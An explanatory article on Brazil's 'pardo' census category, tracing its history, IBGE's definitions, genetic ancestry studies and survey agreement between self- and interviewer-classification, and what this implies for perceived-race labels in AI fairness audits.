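# Brazil's "pardo" census category and perceived-race labels in AI fairness audits

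## What are Brazil's pardo category and the race labels used in AI audits?

Pardo is one of the five answers to the "colour or race" question in Brazil's census. English-language writers usually translate it as "brown" or "mixed", and it was the largest category in the 2022 census. A perceived-race label records what race somebody thought the person in a photograph or profile looked like. Researchers use these labels to test whether an AI system, such as one that recognises faces, makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.

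Appearance links Brazil's pardo category to the race labels used in AI audits. Pardo is reputed to follow looks rather than descent, and annotators, who label data according to instructions, often have little besides looks to judge by. Brazil has counted people as pardos, on and off, since its first census in 1872.

### The five categories and the word negro

In the 2022 census, IBGE, Brazil's national statistics institute, asked this question about each resident: "A sua cor ou raça é: branca, preta, amarela, parda ou indígena?" The adjectives are feminine because they describe *cor* (colour) and *raça* (race); a man is branco, preto or pardo. The shares below come from IBGE's *Censo Demográfico 2022 Identificação étnico-racial da população, por sexo e idade* (2023), and the head counts come from IBGE's slides presenting the same results.

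| Category | Usual translation | Share of population, 2022 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parda | brown, mixed | 45.3% | 92,083,286 |
| Branca | white | 43.5% | 88,252,121 |
| Preta | black | 10.2% | 20,656,458 |
| Indígena | Indigenous | 0.6% | 1,227,642 |
| Amarela | "yellow", of East Asian origin | 0.4% | 850,130 |

The Indigenous figure rises to 0.8% if it includes the 467,194 people in Indigenous localities who gave another colour or race but then said yes when the census taker asked whether they considered themselves Indigenous. The same person can therefore answer pardo to the colour or race question and still identify as Indigenous in the follow-up.

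IBGE defines the five categories in different ways. Anyone who declares themselves white is counted as white. Amarela is for people of Japanese, Chinese, Korean or similar origin. Parda covers anyone who declares it or who identifies with a mixture of two or more of the other options. This very broad category can include both a woman in Bahia with black and white grandparents and a man in Amazonas with Portuguese and Indigenous ancestors. The pardo share of the population also varies by region. Pardos make up 65.2% of the population of the Legal Amazon, the official region around the rainforest, while 97.4% of residents in Morrinhos do Sul, a small town in the far south, are white. IBGE warns that people may answer by family origin, skin colour, physical features or something else, and that they may understand the five words differently.

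The English word "black" can translate either preto or negro. Preto is a census category. Negro is a legal and political group that combines pretos and pardos. Brazil's Racial Equality Statute, *Lei nº 12.288, de 20 de julho de 2010*, defines the negro population as people who declare themselves preto or pardo in answer to IBGE's question, or who describe themselves in a similar way. By that definition, it included about 112.7 million people in 2022, or 55.5% of the country. Far fewer Brazilians may call themselves negro. Telles (2017), in *Multiple measures of ethnoracial classification in Latin America*, reports that when a survey asked Brazilians to name their colour or race in their own words, 6% used the term negro. If one source gives the black share of the population as a tenth and another as more than half, they are probably translating preto and negro respectively.

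Brazilian law uses the joint group in job quotas. *Lei nº 15.142, de 3 de junho de 2025* reserves 30% of the openings in federal public service for pretos and pardos, Indigenous people and quilombolas (members of traditional black rural communities). It uses the 2010 statute's definition of pretos and pardos.

### What a fairness audit measures

A fairness audit tests whether an AI system's errors or outputs differ between groups of people. The auditor runs the system on cases with known answers, sorts the people by group label, and compares the groups' error rates.

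*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) tested the face matcher then used in the United Kingdom's Police National Database. An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, and the software compares it with the stored photographs and returns the best matches above a chosen similarity threshold. If the person is not in the database, any match it returns is a false positive. The Laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, using photographs of 401 people whose identities it knew and about 180,000 stored images. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software missed more true matches. The Home Office, which commissioned the test, has since bought a different algorithm.

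The group labels in that audit came from the subjects' own statements of their ethnicity. The results give no separate error rate for the 24 of 401 subjects (6%) classed as "Mixed and Other", because the Laboratory compared only the three largest ethnic groups in the British population. An audit in Brazil that left out the mixed category would exclude the country's largest group.

Auditors often cannot ask the people in photographs how they describe their race. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) tested software that guesses emotions from faces, using FairFace, a public collection of 108,000 images to which annotators had assigned races by looking. FairFace has seven race categories, including White, Black and Latino, but no mixed category. Among the sampled faces to which the software attributed a negative emotion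 such as anger, 23.4% of those labelled White were smiling, compared with 33% of those labelled Black. These results describe people whom annotators saw as White or Black, because the data do not include how the people described themselves.

Changing only the labels can change an audit's result substantially. Suppose an auditor runs one search for each of 1,000 people labelled A and 1,000 people labelled B, and finds 10 false matches in A and 40 in B. The rates are 1% and 4%. A second annotator then reviews the same photographs and moves 200 people from B to A. If none of those 200 had a false match, the rates become 0.8% and 5%, and the software looks more unequal than before. If 20 of them did, both rates become 2.5%. The software made the same 50 errors in each case. The second annotator may not have been careless, since the 200 people may simply have been hard to classify.

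### Four things that "race" can mean in data

Which annotator was right depends on what the auditor means by race. Hanna and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that the word may refer to how people identify themselves, what others take them to be, or their physical features. In Brazil, the list also has to include ancestry, because so much of the argument about pardo concerns it.

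Marina, an imaginary woman, lives in Belém, near the mouth of the Amazon. She has light brown skin and straight dark hair. Her father's family is of Portuguese descent. Her mother had one Indigenous grandmother and one black grandfather.

The census counts Marina as parda because she chose that category herself. This is self-classification, which Hanna and colleagues distinguish from racial identity, a person's own sense of what she is. Marina may think of herself as *morena*, a popular, loosely defined word for brown or dark-haired people, but that is not a census option, so she chooses the nearest one.

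A survey interviewer who meets Marina on a visit to São Paulo, and has to fill in the box without asking, records her as branca. This is observer classification, which Hanna and colleagues call "observed race". The result depends on the observer as well as on Marina, and another interviewer might have written parda. It also depends on what information the observer has. An interviewer hears her accent and way of speaking, while an annotator with a photograph sees only her face, and the lighting can change how it looks. Hanna and colleagues therefore distinguish observed race based on appearance alone from observed race based on interaction.

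Marina's phenotype is her visible physical features, some of which a researcher can record without naming a race. To record skin colour, the researcher can hold a card of colour samples near her face and note the closest shade, or use a spectrophotometer, which measures how much light the skin reflects. Marina might match shade 4 on a card of ten, which places her on a continuum with no marked boundary between white and pardo.

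Finally, her ancestry depends on who her forebears were. A genetic test might estimate it as 70% European, 18% Indigenous and 12% African, and her family could give a similar account from what they know of their history.

Marina can therefore be recorded as parda, branca, shade 4 and a row of percentages without any of these being a mistake. Telles argues that the measures suit different purposes. Self-identification is good for studying identity or willingness to join a political movement. It is a weaker guide to discrimination, which depends on how other people classify someone, and they may ignore how that person identifies. This also applies to audits, where skin shade is the better measure for testing whether a camera handles dark skin badly, and self-identification for testing whether self-described pardos get worse service. Khan and Stinson recorded skin tone alongside FairFace's observed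 races, as an admittedly imperfect stand-in, because they held that nobody can reliably determine race from an image.

### Prejudice of mark and prejudice of origin

The best-known statement of the view that Brazilians judge race by appearance is *Preconceito racial de marca e preconceito racial de origem*, a 1955 essay by the sociologist Oracy Nogueira, who had studied in Chicago from 1945 to 1947. He wanted to explain why American visitors so often failed to see racial prejudice in Brazil when Brazilians of colour had no doubt that it existed. Nogueira thought Brazilian prejudice was different in kind from American prejudice, rather than a milder form of it, as some had suggested.

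He defined prejudice of mark as prejudice based on a person's appearance, mainly physical traits but also gestures and accent. Prejudice of origin requires only the assumption that a person descends from a certain group. He treated Brazil as an approximate case of prejudice of mark and the United States as one of prejudice of origin.

Under prejudice of mark, a Brazilian social club of the time might resist a dark-skinned applicant more than a white one, yet admit him as an exception if his education, profession or money outweighed his colour. Under prejudice of origin, in the United States, a black man with a doctorate faced the same barriers as a black labourer. The part of Nogueira's essay that matters most for labelling is how each kind of prejudice draws the line between groups. Prejudice of origin draws a sharp line, because anyone with known black ancestry counts as black, whatever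 they look like. Under prejudice of mark, Nogueira wrote, the line is indefinite. It shifts with the observer, the person observed, and whether the two are friends or one owes the other deference. But it can't shift so far that the classification plainly contradicts the person's looks, because everyone would find that ridiculous.

He illustrated the contrast with people he had met. A light-skinned Brazilian intellectual, whom everyone at home had always taken for white, suffered discrimination at a Chicago hotel and went through a severe emotional crisis. At an institution for students in the same city, some Brazilians, several of whom had visibly African features, resented a blonde woman who kept company and danced with a black man. They were all astonished to learn that she was considered black in the United States. Marina's race would also have been determined there by her great-grandfather.

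Nogueira called both kinds of prejudice "ideal" concepts, logical exaggerations that real situations approach but never match exactly. He was describing how people treat one another, not how a statistical office counts them. Later writers oversimplify his contrast when they say that race means appearance in Brazil and ancestry in the United States. IBGE's current definition of parda refers to mixture, so descent can also be a basis for identifying with the category.

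### Why the Brazilian record might inform audits

Nogueira thought Brazilians classified each other every day by visible marks, without knowing the person's family history and with no fixed line between categories. An annotator who picks a race for a stranger in a photograph does roughly the same thing. If Nogueira was right that such judgements vary with the observer, the labels in an audit may vary in the same way, and something like the invented example of the 200 relabelled people could happen in a real audit.

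Brazil offers useful evidence on this because some surveys there record both the respondent's own racial classification and the interviewer's. Researchers can check how often the two agree and whether racial gaps in income or schooling change depending on which is used. FairFace contains only the annotators' judgement, so an auditor who relies on it has no self-classification to compare it with. Brazilian institutions also make these judgements when deciding who is eligible for a reserved place. The 2025 quota law requires a procedure to confirm the self-declaration of every candidate who competes for a place reserved for pretos and pardos, and quota panels do this by looking at the candidate.

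Brazil's census differs from the perceived-race labels in AI audits because it officially records how people describe themselves, though one household member may answer for the rest. Survey interviewers and quota panels who classify other people's race are closer counterparts to AI annotators.

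## Does the census category follow appearance, ancestry or self-description?

In the Brazilian census, pardo has at different times been a label that slave owners gave to other people, a code for leftover answers, a heading for several kinds of mixture, and a word that people choose for themselves. Writers on Brazil often treat it as a description of appearance, which this history does not support. For example, Pereira, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic Ancestry and Self-Reported "Skin Color/Race" in the Urban Admixed Population*, introduce the census categories as groups for which skin tone is "the primary defining characteristic".

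### A category for leftover answers

The 1872 census had four options: white, pardo, preto and caboclo, a word for Indigenous people and for people of mixed Indigenous and white descent. Free people stated their own colour. *O Eu e o outro* (Teixeira and Beltrão, 2008), a paper from IBGE's school of statistics, reports that owners or enumerators classified enslaved people, and only as pardo or preto. It cites an 1858 newspaper report about an enslaved man with blue eyes and fair hair who was collecting money to buy his freedom. Under the 1872 rules, a man like him could not have been recorded as white while he was enslaved, whatever his appearance.

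In 1890 the government replaced pardo with *mestiço*. IBGE explains that *mestiço* was for the descendants of unions between black and white people, while caboclo was for people with white and Indigenous ancestors. Both definitions are based on ancestry. The censuses of 1900 and 1920 had no colour question.

When colour returned to the census in 1940, the form had no printed categories. Item 6 of IBGE's *Boletim Individual* (1940) is the word "Côr" followed by a blank line. The worked example on the form is a white travelling salesman, so it didn't show how to record a mixed person. Teixeira and Beltrão quote the accompanying instruction to answer preta, branca or amarela wherever possible and otherwise draw a horizontal line. Some local officials took the three colours as examples, and others took them as a complete list. A line made up 6.1% of answers, and another 15.1% were some other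 word, such as caboclo, mulato or moreno.

The census instructions offered three answers, and "pardo" was not one of them. IBGE classified as pardo both the people who gave another answer and those whose entry was just a line. In most tables it also added the 0.1% who had left the space empty, reasoning that people often did so because they were reluctant to declare mixture. IBGE thus counted about a fifth of the population as pardo, most of whom had given another answer rather than just a line.

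From 1950, the census accepted pardo as an answer, and IBGE let people declare their own category. But it then counted those who called themselves mulato, caboclo or Indigenous as pardo. In 1960 it added an "Indian" category, but only for residents of Indigenous settlements and government posts. If anyone else gave that answer, enumerators had to record them as pardo. An Indigenous woman who moved from a settlement to a town would therefore have changed category even though her appearance, ancestry and self-description stayed the same.

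### From "colour" to "colour or race"

The 1970 census left colour out. IBGE's president at the time later explained that the census commission had consulted specialists and thought it unwise to include the question before somebody had studied it more closely. Bailey and Telles (2006) add, in *Multiracial versus collective black categories*, that Brazil was then a military dictatorship and that one argument for dropping the question was that the country had no race problem. IBGE ran its closer study in 1976, when it let people in a household survey name their colour in their own words, and they used 136 different terms. IBGE nevertheless kept its old categories, and the question came back in 1980 under pressure from academics and activists.

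The 1980 census explained parda with a list: mulata, mestiça, índia, cabocla, mameluca, cafuza. Most of these words refer to mixed ancestry. For example, a mameluca has white and Indigenous parentage, and a cafuza has black and Indigenous parentage. The exception is "índia", which means Indigenous. In the 1991 census, IBGE gave Indigenous people a separate category nationwide and changed the question from "colour" to "colour or race".

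In 2023, IBGE gave two reasons for the new wording. One was the Indigenous category, and the other was an understanding that the classification went far beyond skin colour and phenotype and involved several criteria of belonging. Fifteen years earlier, Teixeira and Beltrão had mentioned only the Indigenous category, as a possible reason. The broader explanation may partly reflect hindsight.

In 2010 IBGE removed the definition of parda from the enumerators' manual. When people asked what the word meant, enumerators gave their own understanding of it. *Estudo sobre critérios de acionamento das categorias de cor ou raça* (Silva, Antunes and colleagues, 2025) describes the field test IBGE ran in 2016 to prepare for the next census. Interviewers asked the color or race question in four ways: with no options, with the five categories, after reading out a definition of parda, and after reading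 out a definition of amarela. An observer recorded how people reacted.

People gave mostly physical reasons for choosing parda. They also mentioned their ancestors' mixed colours, their family's mixed origins, and an official document that already described them as parda.

The test also showed how strongly people interpret the categories as colours. Many people with no East Asian family had chosen amarela, "yellow", as a shade between white and parda. After the interviewer read out IBGE's definition by origin, only 23.2% of the people first declared amarela stayed in that category, and most of the others moved to parda. The number of pardos in the test rose by 29% after the two definitions were read. These figures can't be generalised to the whole country, because IBGE deliberately included households whose amarela answers in 2010 looked doubtful. They do show that some people choose parda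 by shade and that a sentence of explanation can move them into or out of the category.

### What IBGE accepts and what *cor* usually means

Critics of the view that pardo describes appearance tend to stress the mixture in IBGE's 2022 definition of parda, although the definition also includes people who simply declare themselves parda. *Heteroidentificação racial no Brasil* (Rocha, Guilherme and Marsico, 2025) quotes only the part about mixture. The demographer Alves (2024) argues that pardo is the product of some mixture rather than a tone between white and black, a point he first made about an older manual.

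The 2022 rule is looser because it accepts a person's self-description without proof of ancestry. Mixed ancestry is one reason to choose parda, but a woman who knows of no mixture in her family can also choose it, and a woman with one black and one white parent can choose branca instead.

The official criterion is self-identification, and IBGE lets people base their answer on looks, family origin, ethnicity or community belonging. In a separate survey, IBGE asked people how they identified their own colour or race. Skin colour was the most common answer (74%), followed by family origin (62%) and physical traits (54%). At least 36% must have named both skin colour and family origin, so many Brazilians consider both appearance and ancestry. These figures cover people in all the categories, and pardos alone might answer differently.

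Sociologists often put more weight on appearance. Telles (2001), in *Racial Ambiguity among the Brazilian Population*, describes *cor* as a combination of skin colour, hair type, and the shape of the nose and lips. Bailey and Telles hold that colour or race in Brazil refers mainly to appearance rather than descent, since a white Brazilian may have black ancestors. They add that education, wealth, gender and the situation can influence which word people use.

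The two accounts are largely compatible, because IBGE is describing which answers it will accept, while the sociologists are describing what Brazilians usually mean by a word. Telles points out that the Brazilian state has never defined criteria for membership of its racial categories. The lists in the old enumerator manuals mostly assigned words such as cafuza to a category, without defining who was entitled to use them. The 1960 residence rule for Indigenous people was an exception.

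Even people who classify by appearance may have different features in mind. The 1872 census recorded 63.9% of the population of Amazonas as caboclo. Today 68.8% of the state is pardo, and Rocha and colleagues note that every census manual up to 2000 placed caboclo under parda. They infer that most pardos in Amazonas look Indigenous and not African, which matters where quota panels require African features. The inference is plausible but indirect, because nobody recorded those people's features. Silva and colleagues similarly warn that counting all pardos and pretos as Brazilians of African descent ignores the white and Indigenous mixture within the pardo category.

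### When somebody else gives the answer

The census uses self-identification, but an enumerator often speaks to only one person in a household. IBGE asks that person for their own colour or race and for how they think the other residents identify themselves. The answers about other residents are proxy responses. If the husband of Marina, the imaginary woman from Belém, opens the door, he should give the word Marina would use, even if he thinks of her as branca.

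Teixeira and Beltrão measured how often people answered for someone else in IBGE's employment survey of July 1998, which covered 91,390 people in 30,161 households in six metropolitan areas. Only 30.7% of the answers were about the person who gave them. In slightly under 10% of the households with a domestic worker, the worker answered for the family.

The survey asked for each person's colour twice, first in the informant's own words and then from IBGE's list. This let Teixeira and Beltrão compare how people described themselves with how they described the people they lived with. Among those listed as pardo, 31.5% of people answering for themselves had first said "parda", compared with 29.1% when somebody else answered. The figures for "morena" were 55.8% and 57.0%. Informants used some vaguer words more for others than for themselves. For example, among those listed as preto, "escura" (dark)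 made up 4.3% of descriptions of others and 2.9% of self-descriptions.

These differences are small, but the comparison would miss many disagreements because it compares different groups of people, and nobody in the data has both their own answer and a relative's. If a wife listed her husband as pardo and he would have said preto, the figures would not show it.

IBGE's school health survey suggests more strongly that the way answers are collected affects them. Ninth-grade pupils enter their own answers on a device, without an interviewer. In both 2012 and 2015, 4.1% of them chose amarela, compared with 1.0% of the same group in the 2010 census. Proxy response in the census may explain part of the difference, as may the privacy of answering on a device.

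A relative is a very different judge from a stranger because she knows the family and has probably heard the person talk about his colour. Teixeira and Beltrão expect people's views of themselves and of close relatives to resemble each other more than either resembles a stranger's judgement from looks. But the same person can use different words for her own colour. They quote a woman from earlier fieldwork who called her daughter light and herself *escura*, then a moment later called herself *preta* when talking about what she would teach the girl.

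The other exception to self-description is that enumerators sometimes fill in the answer without asking. Telles reports that they do this even though IBGE instructs them to record the respondent's declaration. Some assume they already know the answer, while others feel awkward about the question or are rushing through items they think unimportant. The census results include these observer classifications as if they were self-classifications.

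Telles gives no estimate of how often this happens, and the research he relies on dates from the 1990s. It could still happen, since enumerators completed 98.9% of questionnaires face to face in 2022, and residents filled in only 0.6% themselves online.

### African ancestry and declared colour

If people chose their category by descent alone, genetic ancestry should predict it closely. The largest test comes from ELSA-Brasil, a long-term health study of 15,105 current and retired employees of universities and research institutes in six state capitals. Participants were aged 35 to 74 when they joined in 2008–2010 and stated their own colour or race.

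In *Context-dependence of race self-classification*, Chor, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used 192 genetic markers to estimate the African, European and Native American ancestry of 9,333 people. They started with the 9,834 participants who had genetic data and excluded 116 with no valid answer on colour, as well as 281 people of Asian descent and 104 Indigenous people, whose groups were too small to analyse. The typical African share was 56.4% among pretos and 26.5% among pardos. Pardos had more European ancestry than any other kind, at 58.9%.

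Chor and colleagues then calculated how the odds of each answer changed with every additional ten percentage points of African ancestry, holding age, sex, education, income and the neighbourhood's racial make-up constant. An odds multiplier of 1 would mean that ancestry made no difference.

| City | People analysed | Typical share of pretos and pardos in the neighbourhood | Odds multiplier, preto rather than white | Odds multiplier, pardo rather than white |
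|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador | 938 | 75.1% | 3.98 | 2.74 |
| Belo Horizonte | 1,473 | 42.8% | 8.98 | 2.75 |
| Vitória | 556 | 41.7% | 9.31 | 3.68 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 1,574 | 31.2% | 4.41 | 2.04 |
| São Paulo | 4,289 | 24.3% | 2.84 | 1.81 |
| Porto Alegre | 503 | 11.9% | 14.12 | 4.29 |

Considering only the answers preto and white, the chance of answering preto rises from 50% to 74% in São Paulo, and from 50% to 93% in Porto Alegre, with ten more percentage points of African ancestry. The Porto Alegre figure is imprecise (the odds multiplier has a 95% confidence interval of 6.08 to 32.81) because only a quarter of the participants there had genetic data.

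As African ancestry increases, the chance of answering preto keeps rising, while the chance of answering pardo rises and then falls as more people answer preto instead. The ancestry level at which pardo peaks, and the height of that peak, vary by city. Among people with 25–30% African ancestry, the chance of answering pardo was about 30% in Porto Alegre and about 60% in Salvador.

Chor and colleagues suggest that Porto Alegre, which has few pardos, is closer to a sharp two-way division between black and white, so a small increase in African ancestry is more likely to change a person's category. This fits the contrast with Salvador but does not hold as a general rule, because São Paulo is much whiter than Salvador and has the lowest multipliers of all.

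Education and neighbourhood also affected how people answered. In neighbourhoods where pretos and pardos were less than 60% of residents, a university degree cut the odds of answering pardo rather than white by 54%, at the same level of African ancestry. In São Paulo, each ten-percentage-point increase in the neighbourhood's share of pretos and pardos raised those odds by 30%, but in Salvador the share had no clear effect.

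The sample limits how widely these results apply. University employees are better educated than most Brazilians, and the study missed the richest and the poorest. None of the six cities is in the Amazon, so the results provide little evidence about pardos whose non-European ancestry is mainly Indigenous.

Other samples show the same broad pattern. Pereira and colleagues studied 841 people chosen to represent the population of São Paulo city and found median African ancestry of 7.4% among whites, 26.5% among pardos and 56.1% among pretos. Yet they call the link between ancestry and declared colour notably weak for individuals. *Genomic ancestry and ethnoracial self-classification based on 5,871 community-dwelling Brazilians* also reports that African ancestry rises from white to pardo to preto, with more overlap between the categories in Salvador than at its two other sites.

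*Assessment of the Relationship between Self-Declared Ethnicity, Mitochondrial Haplogroups and Genomic Ancestry* reports that 37.6% of 367 Brazilians who called themselves white carried African mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. This DNA traces a single line of ancestors, so it may come from one African woman many generations back. Under the American rule of descent, a person known to have one such ancestor would have been classified as black.

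These results do not settle whether people who call themselves pardo go by their appearance or by what they know of their families. Chor and colleagues did not measure skin colour or features, and because ancestry affects appearance, either basis would produce a correlation between ancestry and self-description. The results do rule out a fixed ancestral threshold for being pardo, because the same share of African ancestry corresponds to different answers in different cities.

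### What "phenotype-based" can fairly mean

The phrase is reasonable as a contrast with the United States. Having an African ancestor does not by itself make a white Brazilian pardo, and Brazilians most often mention skin colour when they explain their own classification.

The census category "pardo" is self-declared, not phenotype-based, although appearance weighs heavily in the answers and a relative may answer on someone's behalf. IBGE sets no standard of skin or hair that a pardo must meet, so two sisters who look alike can answer parda and branca, and both answers are correct. The answers that come closest to being purely phenotype-based are those that enumerators fill in without asking, which are errors under IBGE's rules.

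## How often do observers agree on who is pardo?

In *Referential Ambiguity in the Calculus of Brazilian Racial Identity* (1970), the anthropologist Marvin Harris asked 100 Brazilians to assign racial terms to the same set of drawn faces. He found a high degree of "referential ambiguity", meaning that different people applied the same term to different faces. Even within one community, people differed in which terms they used and which they treated as opposites. Harris concluded that Brazilians had no common code for racial identity and argued that this kind of ambiguity could be socially useful.

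Like annotators, Harris's informants judged people by face alone, but they could use any word they liked. If one person calls a face *mulato* and another calls it *moreno claro* (light brown), both might still choose pardo from the census list. The experiment therefore shows that Brazilians lacked a shared vocabulary, but not how often they would agree on who is pardo. Harris called it a preliminary attempt.

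### The 1995 survey

A better test came 25 years later with *300 Anos de Zumbi* (1995), by Datafolha, the polling arm of the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*. It was the first national survey in which both the interviewer and the respondent classified the respondent's colour, and it covered about 5,000 people aged 16 or over in urban areas. Before asking anything, the interviewer recorded each person's colour using the five census categories, without the person's knowledge. The interviewer then asked the person to describe their colour in their own words, and then to choose from the same five categories.

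Telles and Lim (1998), in *Does it Matter Who Answers the Race Question?*, compared how 4,000 people classified their own race with how interviewers classified it. They included only people who had stated their income and whose race both they and the interviewer had classified as white, pardo or preto.

| Person's own choice | Interviewer: white | Interviewer: pardo | Interviewer: preto | Total |
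|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,981 | 247 | 9 | 2,237 |
| Pardo | 248 | 872 | 108 | 1,228 |
| Preto | 12 | 213 | 310 | 535 |
| Total | 2,241 | 1,332 | 427 | 4,000 |

The two sides agreed in the cells on the diagonal: 1,981 + 872 + 310 = 3,163 people, or 79.1%.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Interviewers classified 56.0% of people as white, and 55.9% of people classified themselves as white. If the two answers were unrelated, both would be "white" in 0.560 × 0.559 = 31.3% of cases. The same calculation gives 10.2% for pardo and 1.4% for preto, so chance would produce about 43% agreement.

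Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement gets from chance towards perfection:

kappa = (0.791 − 0.430) / (1 − 0.430) = 0.361 / 0.570 = 0.63

Interviewers and respondents thus covered a little under two thirds of the distance between guessing and complete agreement.

Agreement varies widely between the categories, which the overall figure does not show. Agreement on a single category can be measured by doubling the number of people whom both sides put there and dividing by the sum of the two sides' totals for that category. For pardo this is 2 × 872 / (1,228 + 1,332) = 0.68. The last column of the next table gives kappa, which corrects for chance, for each category against the other two combined.

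| Category | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Pardo | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Preto | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Preto has the lowest simple agreement, but pardo has the lowest agreement after correcting for chance, because two people are more likely to agree by chance on a large category than on a small one. Pardo is also the category between white and preto, and 816 of the 837 disagreements involved it. The other 21 were between white and preto. Interviewers called 1,332 people pardo, but 247 of them called themselves white and 213 called themselves preto, a total of 460 (35%).

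The percentage table in Telles and Lim's paper swaps the two sets of totals, so interviewers appear to use preto more often than respondents do. The paper's counts show that respondents used it more often. Telles's 2001 analysis of about 4,500 people from the same survey also shows this, with 13.2% calling themselves preto and interviewers giving that label to 10.7%.

### What the 79% leaves out

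Interviewers told the survey's director that they were rarely unsure of a person's colour. They referred the few doubtful cases to a central committee, which usually confirmed their first impression. Yet about one person in five saw their own colour differently. An observer's confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether the person would agree.

Part of the disagreement may come from translating everyday words into census ones. When Datafolha's interviewers asked people to name their colour in their own words, 34.8% said *moreno* and only 5.9% said *parda*. When offered the census list, 28.6% chose *parda*. Most of the people who chose it had not used the word unprompted, as in IBGE's 1998 employment survey. Someone who thinks of himself as *moreno* might reasonably choose either pardo or white.

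The figure also leaves out everyone whom either side classed as Indigenous or amarela. Only four people called themselves Indigenous in their own words, but 326 chose that category from the list, and interviewers assigned it to 55. For amarela, 141 people chose the category from the list, and interviewers assigned it to 28. Including these people would lower agreement across all five categories to about 73% at most. The exclusion matters particularly for pardo because the category overlaps with Indigenous ancestry.

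A more basic limit is that the survey compared an observer with the person observed, not with another observer. Telles and Lim would have liked a panel of interviewers in each region, but the cost ruled it out. If two interviewers each disagree with people's own answers 21% of the time, they could agree with each other in anything from 58% of cases, if they never disagree with the same person, to 100%, if they disagree with the same people in the same way. The 79% is therefore not directly comparable with figures for agreement between AI annotators, who are all observers.

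### Education, sex and place

If the disagreements were random, they would blur the differences between groups without favouring anyone. Telles found that they were not random. He used a statistical model to estimate how the chance of agreement varied with a person's education, age, sex and the share of whites in the local urban area. These are his estimates for people who called themselves white:

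| Education | Interviewer agrees, city 20% white | Interviewer agrees, city 70% white |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 65% | about 85% |
| Medium | 83% | over 95% |
| High | 92% | over 95% |

Salvador is an example of the first kind of city and São Paulo of the second. If a poorly educated man in Salvador calls himself white, there is about a one in three chance that the interviewer will classify him as something else. An interviewer in São Paulo will almost certainly agree with a graduate who calls himself white.

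Among people who called themselves pardo, interviewers tended to give lighter labels to those with more education. They classed the least educated as preto about 15% of the time and almost never did so with the rest. They classed highly educated pardos as white about 40% of the time in cities like São Paulo and a little over 20% of the time in cities like Salvador.

Telles thinks the cities differ because places with fewer whites have a longer history of mixture, so more of the people there who call themselves white look close to the boundary with pardo. Interviewers in different cities may also draw the line differently. The survey can't separate the two explanations, because nobody measured skin colour or features. If Telles is right about place, the older fieldwork gave an exaggerated picture of the country as a whole, because, as he points out, Harris and others worked mainly in towns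 where most people were not white.

Telles found that interviewers agreed with only about 20% of highly educated women who called themselves preta, compared with about 40% of those with low education and 60% of those with medium education. He suggests that interviewers avoided the label out of courtesy, because it carries a stigma and Brazilians treat women more cordially. But the women did not know that anyone was classifying them, so the courtesy would have been a habit rather than an attempt to spare their feelings.

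Telles treats the 20% figure with too little caution. It is a model's estimate, and the sample contained only about 14 such women. The part of the estimate specific to highly educated women is 1.6 times its standard error, while the usual test for statistical significance requires about 2. The estimate also varies by city. Telles's published coefficients give 20% for a woman of 35 in a city that is 20% white, but 45% for the same woman in a city that is 70% white. For a man of the same age and education in the first city, they give about 62%. A difference between the sexes at this end of the scale is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

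Age mattered too. Younger people whom interviewers saw as pardo were more likely than older ones to call themselves white. They were also more likely to call themselves preto, though this difference was less clear. Telles takes this as a sign that young people were turning away from the middle category.

Because of these patterns, the people whom observers call pardo differ somewhat from those who call themselves pardo. In Telles and Lim's sample, 6.6% of self-declared pardos had been to college, compared with 5.4% of those whom interviewers called pardo. In the same sample, 32.3% of self-declared pardos lived in the Northeast, Brazil's poorest region, compared with 35.6% of those whom interviewers called pardo. Both differences are modest, but they tend to make the observer-classified group poorer, which affects income comparisons.

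### Does money whiten, and who does the whitening?

The Brazilian saying "money whitens" was also a hypothesis for decades, and researchers who worked in small towns in the 1950s disagreed about it. Harry Hutchinson described rich, educated people in a Bahian town who had visible African ancestry but whom everyone called white. Charles Wagley doubted that anyone's classification changed, and thought success only made darker people more acceptable to whites. *Racial Identity in Brazil* (Harris, 1964) quotes a 1961 warning from the statistics agency that the label "white" was bestowed in Rio "with a liberality that would be inconceivable in Washington".

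The saying could mean that successful people describe themselves as lighter, or that others see them as lighter. A disagreement between a person's own label and an interviewer's doesn't show which happened. If an interviewer writes branca for Marina, the imaginary woman who calls herself parda, he may have whitened her, or she may have chosen a darker category than most people would give her. Without a separate record of her appearance, "whitening" only means that one label is lighter than the other.

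Researchers can check whether the gap between self-chosen and interviewer-assigned categories changes with status. If successful people whiten themselves, better-educated respondents should more often choose a lighter category than the interviewer assigns them, whereas if observers whiten them, the interviewer's category should more often be the lighter one.

The 1995 survey supports the second account. Interviewers gave 473 people a lighter category than they had chosen and 364 a darker one. Telles and Lim found that those given a lighter category tended to be better off and those given a darker one worse off. Telles's model also supports this account for education. Interviewers were more likely to class educated pardos as white, but among people whom interviewers saw as pardo, those with a medium level of education were less likely than the least educated to call themselves white.

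An earlier study found the reverse. The sociologist Nelson do Valle Silva reported in 1994 that people in São Paulo city who chose a lighter category than their interviewer did had higher incomes and more education than people whom both placed in the darker category. Telles notes as a weakness that 29% of the sample described themselves in terms that had no equivalent among the interviewers' categories.

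The Pesquisa Social Brasileira, a national survey in 2002, again recorded both classifications. *Racial Reclassification and Political Identity Formation* (De Micheli 2020) breaks down the mismatches by education. The number of people in each row is calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Education | People | Chose a lighter category than the interviewer's | Same category | Chose a darker category |
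|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than primary | 393 | 17.8% | 69.5% | 12.7% |
| Primary | 272 | 18.0% | 74.3% | 7.7% |
| High school | 325 | 10.5% | 78.2% | 11.4% |
| University | 77 | 11.7% | 77.9% | 10.4% |
| All | 1,067 | 15.2% | 73.9% | 10.9% |

Overall agreement was 73.9%, lower than in 1995. In a reversal from that year, more people classified themselves as lighter than the interviewer did (162) than as darker (116). This excess came entirely from people who had not gone beyond primary school. Among those with a high school or university education, 43 classified themselves as lighter and 45 as darker.

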